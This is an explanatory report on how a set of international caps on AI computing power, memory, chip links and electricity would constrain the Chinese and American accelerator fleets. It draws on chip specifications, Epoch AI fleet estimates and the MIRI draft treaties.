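# Whom a set of AI hardware caps would constrain: Chinese and American chip fleets compared

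## What the caps would limit

AI models run on accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of such models, like Nvidia's B300 or Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres to train new models and to run finished ones for users. A country's fleet is all the accelerators that its companies and government own or operate. People who study how governments could restrain AI often focus on this hardware, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists the reasons. The most capable models need enormous amounts of it. Governments can count, find and withhold chips, unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. And a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips.

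If the United States and China agreed to limit AI hardware, they could cap only total computing power, or they could set separate caps on computing power, memory, the links between chips, and electric power. Under separate caps, a fleet stops growing when it reaches the first one (the binding cap) and has unused room, or slack, under the others. Fleets built differently can reach different caps first, so the same set of caps may limit one country through memory and the other through computing power.

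### The five quantities

Computing power is the rate at which a chip does arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One PFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s. The rate depends on the number format, because chips can work with numbers 16, 8 or 4 bits long (FP16, FP8 and FP4) and do more operations per second in the shorter formats. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, does 0.99 PFLOP/s in FP16 and about twice that in FP8. Analysts often divide a chip's peak computing power by the H100's and state the result in H100-equivalents. FLOP without the "per second" is an amount of arithmetic, such as the total used to train a model.

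Memory capacity, in gigabytes (GB), sets how much of a model one chip can hold. The chip has to store the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, and a cache of intermediate results for every conversation in progress. Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second (TB/s), is how fast the processor can read that memory. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, Huawei's 910C and its newer 950PR both have 128 GB, but the 910C reads its memory twice as fast. The 910C uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies right beside the processor, connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. The 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type.

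The largest models do not fit on one chip, so the speed of the links between chips matters. It is measured in gigabytes per second (GB/s) per chip. In Nvidia's current racks, each of the 72 chips can send data to the others at 900 GB/s, but to chips outside the rack at only 100 GB/s. Chips joined by the fast links form a scale-up domain, which works almost as one machine. The slower network that joins these domains into a cluster is the scale-out network. A treaty could limit the speed of either network or the number of chips in a domain.

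A site's power supply, measured in megawatts, limits how many chips it can run, because the chips, the network equipment and the cooling all draw on it. Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation, Blackwell, so a cap fixed in megawatts would permit more computing each time an owner replaced old chips with new ones.

### Training, prefill and decode

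A machine can have plenty of one of these quantities and too little of another because AI tasks use them in varying proportions. Running a finished model (inference) has two stages. In prefill, the machine processes the user's prompt. In decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

Prefill processes all the tokens of the prompt together, so the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens. Decode cannot do this for a single user because each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip must reread the weights and the conversation's cache for every token it writes.

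For an idealised estimate of the difference, suppose a model has 200 billion weights in FP4, which fill 100 GB, and every token needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 400 billion operations. Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same compute die, which can perform 2 PFLOP/s in FP4. The 950PR reads its memory at 1.6 TB/s and the 950DT at 4 TB/s.

| One chip, one user | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
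|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic for a 2,000-token prompt | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Reading all the weights once | 0.063 s | 0.025 s |
| Arithmetic for one token of the answer | 0.0002 s | 0.0002 s |
| Fastest possible writing speed | 16 tokens/s | 40 tokens/s |

In prefill, the arithmetic takes far longer than reading from memory, so the two chips finish at about the same time. In decode, reading from memory takes over a hundred times longer than the arithmetic, so the processor is mostly idle and the 950DT writes 2.5 times as fast as the 950PR. Real services do much better than these figures because they write answers for many users in one pass through the weights, and because many models use only some of their weights for each token. But the chip still has to fetch every user's cache separately. Epoch AI also describes prefill as depending mainly on arithmetic and decode as depending mainly on bandwidth.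 Huawei markets the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for work where bandwidth matters.

Training also depends on the links between chips. The developer divides the work among many chips, and each calculates how the model's weights should change to fit its share of the data. The chips must then exchange these corrections before the next step can begin. According to Epoch AI, developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips. At that scale, processors lose time waiting for data from other parts of the cluster. If the network is already limiting a training run, faster arithmetic on each chip does little to speed it up.

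A cap on one quantity leaves a builder free to increase the others. If a treaty counted only FLOP/s, the 950PR and the 950DT would use the same allowance, so an owner could replace 950PRs with 950DTs and get much faster decoding without raising the national total. If it counted only HBM, an owner could add chips that use slower types of memory and lose little prefill speed.

Huawei has already done something like this under a supply limit, a ceiling set by a country's own factories or power grid without any treaty. American export controls restrict its access to HBM, and China's memory makers have only begun to produce their own. Epoch AI interprets the 950PR as a response to that shortage, in which Huawei put slower, plentiful memory into a chip for prefill and kept its scarce HBM for the 950DT. Huawei also makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384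 chips in one scale-up domain, and it has announced a system of 8,192. Spreading a model over that many chips provides more total memory and leaves each chip with less of the model to hold. Nvidia is lowering the memory specification of next year's flagship because memory has become expensive and hard to get.

These substitutes have drawbacks. Huawei cannot give every pair among 8,192 chips a full-speed connection, so performance depends on where in the network a piece of work runs and how well the software arranges it. The larger domains also use more electricity and fail more often. Epoch AI judges that they may narrow Huawei's disadvantage, but that evidence from production use is too thin to conclude they remove it. The argument for capping several quantities together is that an owner who gets around a memory cap by connecting more chips would then run into the cap on links or power.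 However, each added cap must also be defined and inspected.

### The two draft agreements

No published treaty text contains such a set of caps. The closest are two drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. The first, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), sets out a full agreement led by the United States and China. The other, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, shares most of its wording with the first. It is on the website If Anyone Builds It and accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

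Both proposals mainly limit the amount of training. They ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Developers must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and accept monitoring. Scher and colleagues set the 10^24 limit a little below the training compute of the leading models of mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

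A rule on hardware supports this. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) must be in a declared facility under inspection. The drafts measure H100-equivalents by Total Processing Performance, which is twice the chip's trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second, times the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. For the H100 in FP16 that gives 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore scores the same. The threshold of 16 follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s at 50% utilisation in FP8 need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, so someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could finish a small run but would struggle to complete a banned one.

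Above the line, a country may own any number of chips if they are all in monitored sites. The one exception in the November report is Article VI, paragraph 7, which creates a power to limit the total number of AI chips produced each year. The agreement's Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, holds this power so that neither side can build up a stock for a sudden breakout. Article VI of the treaty draft has no such paragraph.

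Memory, links and power do appear in both texts, mostly as things to watch. Inspectors would monitor the factories that make HBM, each country's register of clusters would list the interconnects, and power readings would serve as evidence of what a site is doing. Article VII goes further and permits restrictions on how chips in declared clusters operate:

- on bandwidth and latency between chips, or between chips and their data-centre network;
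- on the number or rate of operations, or on memory bandwidth;
- on the number formats that chips may use.

The stated purpose of restricting links, speed and memory bandwidth is to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training, while limits on number format would separate AI work from other computing. Scher and colleagues use links as their example. With 2025 algorithms, training needs far more bandwidth between chips than inference does, so a site with slow network cables can run models for users but cannot practically train a large one. Under the November report, a technical body would impose such restrictions, and either the United States or China could veto them. The treaty draft would give oversight to a council of 15 members that decides most matters by majority.

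The hardware articles of both drafts set no separate national limit on memory, links or electric power. An Article VII restriction would slow the chips at a declared site but would not stop their owner from opening another.

Scher and colleagues count in FLOP/s because, they write, operations per second matter more in training than other properties such as HBM. That is a reasonable simplification for an agreement meant to stop large training runs. It fits less well if governments also want to limit how much AI work a country can do with models it already has, since memory bandwidth matters most in decode. The drafts mostly leave that problem aside. In August 2025 the drafters judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough that running them would speed progress toward superintelligence, but that judgement may not last. *The Closing Window* (2026), which takes its regime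 from the November report, adds that inference would also need monitoring if catastrophically dangerous systems were created.

Other proposals also define their limits in terms of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the thresholds in eight of them, and only four give numbers, all in FLOP, FLOP/s or H100s. The strictest speed limits it lists, under the names Miotti and Aguirre, are 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at FP16. None of its categories covers memory, links or power.

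Although the numbers are lacking, the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that operations per second, memory and the connections between devices are all measurable. It describes tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors that a data centre could add to existing chips. These would record energy use and communication patterns but not the computation itself. The experts it cites range from those who think verification mechanisms could be built into the hardware in two years for tens of millions of dollars to those who think this is impossible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist at the quality a treaty would need.

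Governments are far from agreeing to such caps. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. In November they reached an unwritten understanding about human control of military decisions, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. No published account of either meeting mentions limits on hardware. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

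## Count each side's chips

The MIRI drafts would require each country to register its large clusters. Without registers, outsiders have to estimate the two fleets from company accounts, customs records, reports of production plans and satellite images. Epoch AI does much of this work in public, and others build on it. The Federal Reserve (2026), for example, takes its AI cluster data from Epoch AI. An error in Epoch AI's models would therefore carry over into comparisons that look independent.

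### What one chip contributes

The table lists, for each chip, the quantities that a treaty might cap. The values are the makers' peak ratings, except those marked with a tilde, which are calculated from other published figures. An asterisk marks chips that first shipped in 2026 or have yet to ship, whose ratings are still mostly their makers' claims. Link speeds are for one direction, so they are half the two-way totals that Huawei and Nvidia advertise.

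| Chip | Ships from | FP8, PFLOP/s | FP4, PFLOP/s | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Link, TB/s | Power, W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | early 2025 | none (~0.78 in FP16) | none | 128 | 3.2 | 0.39 | not listed |
| Ascend 950PR* | early 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 | 1.0 | not listed |
| Ascend 950DT* | late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 (or 96) | 4.0 | 1.0 | not listed |
| Ascend 960DT* | early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 | 1.1 | not listed |
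| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1.98 | none | 80 | 3.35 | 0.45 | 700 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | ~4.5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 | 0.9 | 1,000–1,400 |
| Nvidia Rubin* | late 2026 | ~17.5 | 35 | 288 | 22 | 1.8 | 1,800–2,300 |

The Ascend ratings come from a roadmap that Huawei updated in September 2026, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*. Nvidia gives Rubin two FP4 ratings, 35 PFLOP/s for training and 50 for inference. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) explains that the chip can approach 50 only when the data contain many zeros it can skip, and that many engineers doubt it will. Chu, Patel and Nishball also expect the first Rubins to read their memory at closer to 20 TB/s than 22, because the memory makers are struggling to meet Nvidia's specification.

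Most of these chips do twice as many operations per second in FP4 as in FP8, but the B300 does about three times as many. Nvidia made the B300's FP4 rate 50% higher than that of the first Blackwell chips and apparently left the FP8 rate unchanged.

The B300 has 6.75 times the FP4 speed of the Ascend 950DT but only twice the memory and twice the memory bandwidth, and its link is slightly slower. The 960DT, if Huawei delivers it as announced, will have more memory bandwidth than the B300 but less than a third of its FP4 speed. An Ascend fleet with the same computing power as an Nvidia fleet would therefore have far more memory and more link capacity.

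Huawei's roadmap lists no power ratings, so evidence about electricity use has to come from working sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs 910Cs and older 910Bs. Epoch AI estimates from satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures that the site holds 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power, which covers the computers and network but not the cooling. That is 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. An H100 is rated at 700 W, and a whole data centre draws roughly twice the rating of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. An H100 therefore needs about 1.4 kW with cooling included, and the Huawei site uses about 50% more than that before cooling. The Huawei estimate comes from only one site, which has no 950s.

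### What Huawei and Nvidia made in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's output is 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Its median estimate for Nvidia is 5.9 million chips, up from 4.5 million. Epoch AI calculates its totals in H100-equivalents by comparing chips' FP8 rates, but uses the FP16 rate for the 910C, which has no FP8 mode.

| 2026 output | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
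|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | ~380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | ~0.79 | ~340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | ~160,000 |
| All Ascend | 1.5 million | ~0.59 | 880,000 |
| All Nvidia | 5.9 million | ~3.9 | 23 million |

Epoch AI published the total of 880,000. The two 950s account for 540,000 of it, and the remaining 340,000 implies a value of 0.79 for the 910C, or 0.78 PFLOP/s in FP16.

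Huawei's output depends on how much memory it can get, so Epoch AI worked out the number of chips of each type from the memory available for it. The figure of 750,000 950PRs comes from a shipping plan reported in the press. Epoch AI accepted the plan as feasible because the 950PR uses slower memory that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT can already make in quantity.

Epoch AI based its 910C estimate on a stockpile of foreign HBM. Chinese firms had bought about 13 million 16 GB stacks before American export controls stopped the trade. Epoch AI assumed that 80% went to Huawei, or 166 million GB. Since then, Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. With one package in five failing in assembly, these would have used up 122 million GB. The remaining 45 million GB would supply 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate. Some of the chips made in 2025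 had used smuggled HBM, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs.

The 950DT needs newer memory than the stockpile contains. Epoch AI estimated that CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC, would supply enough for 240,000 950DTs, in a version with 96 GB instead of 144. Two timing assumptions cut the estimated output from domestic HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Epoch AI treated an analyst firm's estimates of CXMT's capacity as rates reached only at the end of each year, and it allowed five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Another 80,000 950DTs would use smuggled memory. Epoch AI inferred that amount from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls it highly speculative.

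The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. The match with Epoch AI's total is reassuring, but half of that total also comes from a reported Huawei plan, so the two figures may share a source. Demand is certainly high enough to absorb that many chips. Huawei says it cannot make enough for its domestic customers, and according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, half of that chip's estimated output for 2026.

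Almost 40% of Huawei's computing output in 2026 comes from the 910C, which has larger compute dies than the 950. Huawei probably made the 950's dies smaller because too many large ones would be defective when made by SMIC, its Chinese manufacturer. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, and its memory came from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of these foreign parts in 2026, so it may not be able to repeat the 910C's output in later years.

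Nvidia's total also has a weak point, which is its reliance on Rubin chips. Nvidia's chips average 3.9 H100-equivalents each, while a B300 counts for about 2.3 and a Rubin for 8.8. If Nvidia made only these two types, roughly a quarter of its chips would have to be Rubins, and they would supply about half of the 23 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recognised no revenue from Rubin by the end of July. A slow start to Rubin production would take millions of H100-equivalents off the estimate, but Nvidia's total would still be more than ten times Huawei's.

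Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at 6% at the extremes of its confidence intervals. Its 90% intervals for sales of individual chips mostly span a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that new disclosures from Amazon cut the estimate of Trainium2 chips (Amazon's own design) from 2.5 million to 1.4 million, and that revised assumptions raised the estimate of the computing power of Google's chips by 36%. Corrections of that size would change many totals in this field but would not reverse the order of the two countries.

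### What else is in the two fleets

Huawei and Nvidia are two companies, and a fleet includes everything bought over several years from every supplier.

Epoch AI's sales data leave out AI chips from the Chinese companies Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the AI computing power China produces. On that assumption, the other Chinese makers add about 220,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, for a domestic total of 1.1 million.

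China also has a large stock of American chips. Its companies bought Nvidia's H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with successive versions of the export controls, and similar chips from AMD. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power only in the year to April 2026, after official H20 sales paused. Nvidia's chips matter more than their share suggests because, The Straits Times reports, the leading Chinese developers still train their models mostly on them and use domestic chips more to run finished models.

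Since then the United States has begun to license the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory and the same computing power. One condition, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, is that the exports must not reduce the supply available to American customers. Few orders have followed, but large ones could change the Chinese total more than anything Huawei does. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That many H200s equal three million H100-equivalents, over three times Huawei's output for 2026.

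Smuggling has probably added more chips to China's total than licences have. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One of its two methods used a database of alleged diversions from the legal supply chain in 2024 and 2025, corrected for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected cases. The other used the number of brokers reselling such chips inside China and the quantities they handled. Every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so the two methods should give about the same answer, and their results overlapped substantially. Trade records also suggest a gap, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Still, the upper end of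 the smuggling range is more than five times the lower end, which makes smuggling one of the largest uncertainties in the Chinese total.

Part of Nvidia's 23 million goes to other countries, so that figure overstates the American fleet in one respect. It also leaves out the large numbers of chips that American companies own and that they or their partners designed. At the end of 2025 Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Almost 4 million of these were TPUs, its own accelerators (the interval is 3.1 to 4.5 million). Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped about 800,000 more in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice the computing power that Huawei was expected to make in the whole year.

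Amazon's Trainium and AMD's Instinct chips add to this, though Epoch AI is least confident in its Trainium estimates. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has also started shipping the first chip designed for OpenAI. Meta and Microsoft have their own chips too, but Epoch AI leaves these out of its ownership data because the two companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon. An agreement that based its limits on Nvidia's specifications would therefore miss a large part of the American fleet.

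### Counting by owner, location or user

Suppose an American cloud company runs a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese AI developer. The chips are American if a treaty counts by owner, Malaysian if it counts by location, and Chinese if it counts by user. The published estimates use different rules, which partly explains why they put China's share of the world's AI computing power at anywhere from 5% to 15%.

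Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so the computing power that Anthropic uses appears mainly under Amazon and Google. "China" in this dataset means companies based in the People's Republic, whether or not the state has any stake in them. At the end of 2025 they owned just over 5% of the total. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

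The 5% leaves out smuggled chips. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were a quarter of the world's stock, the world had about 20 million, and Chinese companies' recorded share was a little over 1 million. Adding the median estimate for smuggling raises the Chinese total to about 1.8 million, or 9%. The world total doesn't change, because it already included the smuggled chips as Nvidia sales.

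The world total is uncertain. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported Epoch AI's first figure, just over 15 million, in January 2026. The upward correction to the figure for Google's chips later that month explains about 1 million of the difference. Later deliveries may account for some of the rest.

Counts by location give China a somewhat larger share. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips had ended up since 2022, and found 72% in the United States and about 10% in China. An earlier Epoch AI count, based on a database of known clusters, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15% in May 2025. The Federal Reserve treats the database's Chinese figures as lower bounds, because it covers only part of the world's clusters and China discloses little. American companies have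 also expanded faster than Chinese ones, so a count from early 2025 gives China a larger share than one that runs into 2026.

| Counting rule | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies alone) | Just over 5% |
| Owner, with smuggled chips added | End of 2025 | 71% or slightly less | ~9% |
| Location, from customs and production data | 2022–2026 | 72% | About 10% |
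| Location, from known clusters | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |

Counts by user are the hardest to make. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many large systems are available remotely through cloud services, so a system's location doesn't show who is using it. Epoch AI does estimate the chips that individual developers use. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes dividing the megawatts OpenAI adds each year among the types of chip Nvidia was selling at the time. That works for a company whose contracts get a lot of press coverage, but it would be much harder to do for every Chinese company that rents chips abroad.

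Those rentals could be substantial, and neither the owner count nor the smuggling estimate includes them. American law generally permitted such rentals when Epoch AI published its smuggling estimate in April 2026, before the US rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres. Counting rented chips as Chinese would raise China's total and lower the totals of the countries whose companies, many of them American, own the chips.

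The counting rule that negotiators choose also affects what inspectors would have to check. Inspectors can count chips by location if they can enter the buildings. Counting by owner also requires company records, and some data centres belong to joint ventures with several owners. Counting by user would require the cloud companies' customer records, which change whenever a contract changes.

If a country's fleet means the chips that its companies and government own or operate, China's should include smuggled chips, and the American fleet should include chips in American-owned data centres abroad. Rented chips would count toward the country whose cloud company operates them. Counted this way, the United States had at least 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and China had about 1.8 million, a ratio of about 8 to 1.

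The figures for the end of 2026 have to be extrapolated. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock tripled during 2025, which implies that owners added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, 2026 would add about 33 million and bring the world's stock to about 53 million. This is plausible, since the estimate for Nvidia alone is 23 million and Google's TPUs would supply a good part of the rest. If the five American companies keep their 71% share, they would own about 38 million.

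China would have about 3 million, counting the 1.8 million from the end of 2025 and 1.1 million of domestic production but not any H200s or further smuggling. Using the location count's 10% instead would give about 5 million. On these estimates, the American fleet would be 8 to 13 times as large as the Chinese one, a much smaller gap than the 26 to 1 between Nvidia's and Huawei's output for 2026.

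These are totals of chips delivered, some of which are not yet running. Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when the seller books the revenue, and the buyer may take weeks or months to install it. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract retired chips. Inspectors who counted only working chips would find fewer on both sides, and the shortfall would probably be larger in the American fleet, where more of the chips are new.

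## Work out which cap each side reaches first

The method is easier to follow with a fleet of identical chips, though real fleets mix chips of many types and ages. Suppose a treaty caps a country's total computing power, memory and link speed. Each chip the country adds then uses up part of all three allowances.

### The formula

Divide each cap by the amount of that quantity in one chip. The answer is the number of chips that the cap would permit if it were the only one. The largest legal fleet, N, is the smallest of these numbers:

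N = min(C ÷ c, M ÷ m, L ÷ l)

C, M and L are the caps on computing power, memory and links, and c, m and l are the amounts in one chip. Dividing each cap by the matching amount gives the number of chips it allows. The smallest of these numbers is N, and the cap that produces it binds. The slack under another cap is that cap minus N times the chip's amount of that quantity. An electricity cap would add a fourth term, but the example omits it because Huawei has not published the 950DT's power rating.

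The example compares Nvidia's B300 with Huawei's 950DT and gives both countries the same caps: 10 million PFLOP/s in FP4, 300 million GB of memory, and 1 million TB/s of link bandwidth, counted in one direction. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, and nobody has proposed them.

| | Fleet of B300s | Fleet of Ascend 950DTs |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per chip (FP4) | 13.5 PFLOP/s | 2 PFLOP/s |
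| Memory per chip | 288 GB | 144 GB |
| Link speed per chip, one way | 0.9 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s |
| Chips permitted by the computing cap | 741,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Chips permitted by the memory cap | 1,042,000 | 2,083,000 |
| Chips permitted by the link cap | 1,111,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Binding cap | Computing | Links |
| Computing power of the largest legal fleet | 10 million PFLOP/s | 2 million PFLOP/s |

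The American fleet reaches the computing cap first, at 741,000 chips, when it has used 71% of its memory allowance and 67% of its link allowance. The Chinese fleet reaches the link cap first, at 1 million chips, when it has used 48% of its memory allowance and 20% of its computing allowance.

Without the link cap, the Chinese fleet could grow to 2.08 million chips, with 4.2 million PFLOP/s of computing power, before reaching the memory cap. The link cap therefore cuts the computing power China could have by more than half. Removing it would not help the American fleet.

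A fleet first reaches the cap on whatever its chips have most of, relative to the caps. The caps allow 30 GB of memory and 0.1 TB/s of links for every PFLOP/s of computing. A B300 has 21 GB and 0.067 TB/s per PFLOP/s, which is less than the caps allow, so a B300 fleet reaches the computing cap first. A 950DT, whose main weakness is arithmetic, has 72 GB and 0.5 TB/s per PFLOP/s. That is 2.4 times the memory and five times the link speed the caps allow, so a 950DT fleet reaches the link cap first, while it is still far below the computing cap.

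By the same ratios, equal caps are tighter on China per unit of computing. For each PFLOP/s, a Chinese owner of 950DTs uses 3.4 times as much of the memory allowance and 7.5 times as much of the link allowance as an American owner of B300s.

These results depend on the makers' ratings, and sources differ on the B300's. Nvidia lists 108 PFLOP/s of FP4 for a board of eight B300s, or 13.5 each, and a two-way link speed of 1.8 TB/s per chip. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*, a page of specifications from a chip research firm, also gives 13.5, but counts only 268 GB of the memory as usable. An engineering article by Nvidia gives 15 PFLOP/s, which matches the total it states for its 72-chip racks. At 15, the fleet would still reach the computing cap first, at 667,000 chips. It would reach the memory cap first only if the rating were below 9.6 PFLOP/s.

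In the Huawei keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) announced that the 950DT would have 2 PFLOP/s in FP4, 144 GB of memory and 2 TB/s of "total interconnect bandwidth". Epoch AI thinks the 2 TB/s probably counts both directions, and Xu's statement that this is 2.5 times the 910C's speed supports that reading. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists 784 GB/s for the 910C, and a Huawei paper that Epoch AI cites gives about 392 GB/s in one direction. Both the 784 GB/s and the 2 TB/s are therefore two-way figures. If the 2 TB/s were one-way, the link cap would limit the Chinese fleet to 500,000 chips.

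### What one more unit of a cap is worth

If negotiators raised the link cap by 1 TB/s, China could add one 950DT, which would bring 2 PFLOP/s of computing power, 144 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The United States would gain nothing, because it already has 333,000 TB/s of link allowance that it can't use.

Raising the computing cap by 13.5 PFLOP/s instead would let the United States add one B300. China would gain nothing, because it already has 8 million PFLOP/s of unused room under that cap. Raising the memory cap would help neither country.

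Raising the link cap by 1 TB/s would let China add 2 PFLOP/s of computing power and the United States none. Economists call this gain the cap's shadow price. For any binding cap, it equals one chip's computing power divided by the amount of the capped quantity in that chip.

A shadow price holds only until the fleet reaches the next cap. As the link cap rises from 1 million TB/s to 2.08 million TB/s, China gains 2 PFLOP/s for each extra TB/s. Beyond that, the memory cap binds, and raising the link cap further adds no computing power. Each extra gigabyte of memory, which added none before, now allows about 0.014 PFLOP/s. For the United States, the computing cap binds until it reaches 14.1 million PFLOP/s, and then the memory cap binds instead.

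Negotiators could also cut the memory cap from 300 million GB to 213 million without removing any chips from either fleet. Cutting the computing cap to 2 million PFLOP/s would not affect the Chinese fleet but would remove four-fifths of the American one.

The value of relaxing a cap also depends on how the owner uses the chips. If the link allowance rises by 1 TB/s, a company that mainly runs decode would benefit more from the 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth that comes with the extra 950DT, while a company that mainly runs prefill would benefit more from the chip's 2 PFLOP/s.

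### Three meanings of "binds"

The formula describes a fleet that starts from nothing and grows until it meets a limit. A treaty would apply to fleets that already exist, and people then say that a cap "binds" in three different senses:

- the fleet would reach this cap before the others as it grew;
- the fleet exceeds this cap today;
- the fleet will probably exceed this cap if its owners carry out their present plans.

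A cap can bind in one of these senses but not in another. Adding up what a fleet's existing chips contain is enough to test whether it exceeds a cap today, without using the formula.

The American fleet had passed all three illustrative caps by the end of 2025. Its roughly 14 million H100-equivalents could do about 28 million PFLOP/s in FP8, and many of the newer chips are faster in FP4. If each H100-equivalent came with an H100's 80 GB of memory and 0.45 TB/s of link bandwidth, the fleet had about 1.1 billion GB of memory and 6 million TB/s of link bandwidth. Many of the chips have different proportions, but the memory and bandwidth totals would exceed the caps even if they were half as large.

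*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that China had acquired about 600,000 Huawei Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 adds 1.5 million Ascends. Leaving out the 910Bs, these chips have a combined link speed of about 1.5 million TB/s, about 50% above the link cap. That total includes the 950DTs, which have barely begun to arrive. The first cluster built from them started work in November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), a report in Russian that cites the South China Morning Post. But the 950PRs and 910Cs alone come to 1.17 million TB/s, so China would exceed the link cap without the 950DTs.

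The memory in those Ascends totals about 303 million GB, almost exactly the cap. ChinaTalk also counts 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s. Even if each had only the H100's 80 GB, they would add 120 million GB. A treaty that counted only HBM would leave out the 950PR's slower memory, but the other Ascends and the H20s would still have about 327 million GB.

China will have computing power equal to about 3 million H100s at the end of 2026, or 6 million PFLOP/s in FP8. Most of its older chips have no FP4 mode, so they can't run faster by using shorter numbers. Running the 950s in FP4 adds another 1 million PFLOP/s, for a total of about 7 million.

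| Quantity | Cap | American fleet, end of 2025 | Chinese fleet, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, million PFLOP/s | 10 | 28 or more | ~7 |
| Memory, million GB | 300 | ~1,100 | 420 or more |
| Links, million TB/s | 1 | ~6 | 1.5 or more |

The United States breaches all three caps. China breaches two and stays under the computing cap, though that result depends on how the treaty counts chips. If the treaty counted chips by location, China would have an estimated 5 million H100-equivalents, or about 11 million PFLOP/s, slightly over the cap. Counting by user would also raise the Chinese total, because ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million).

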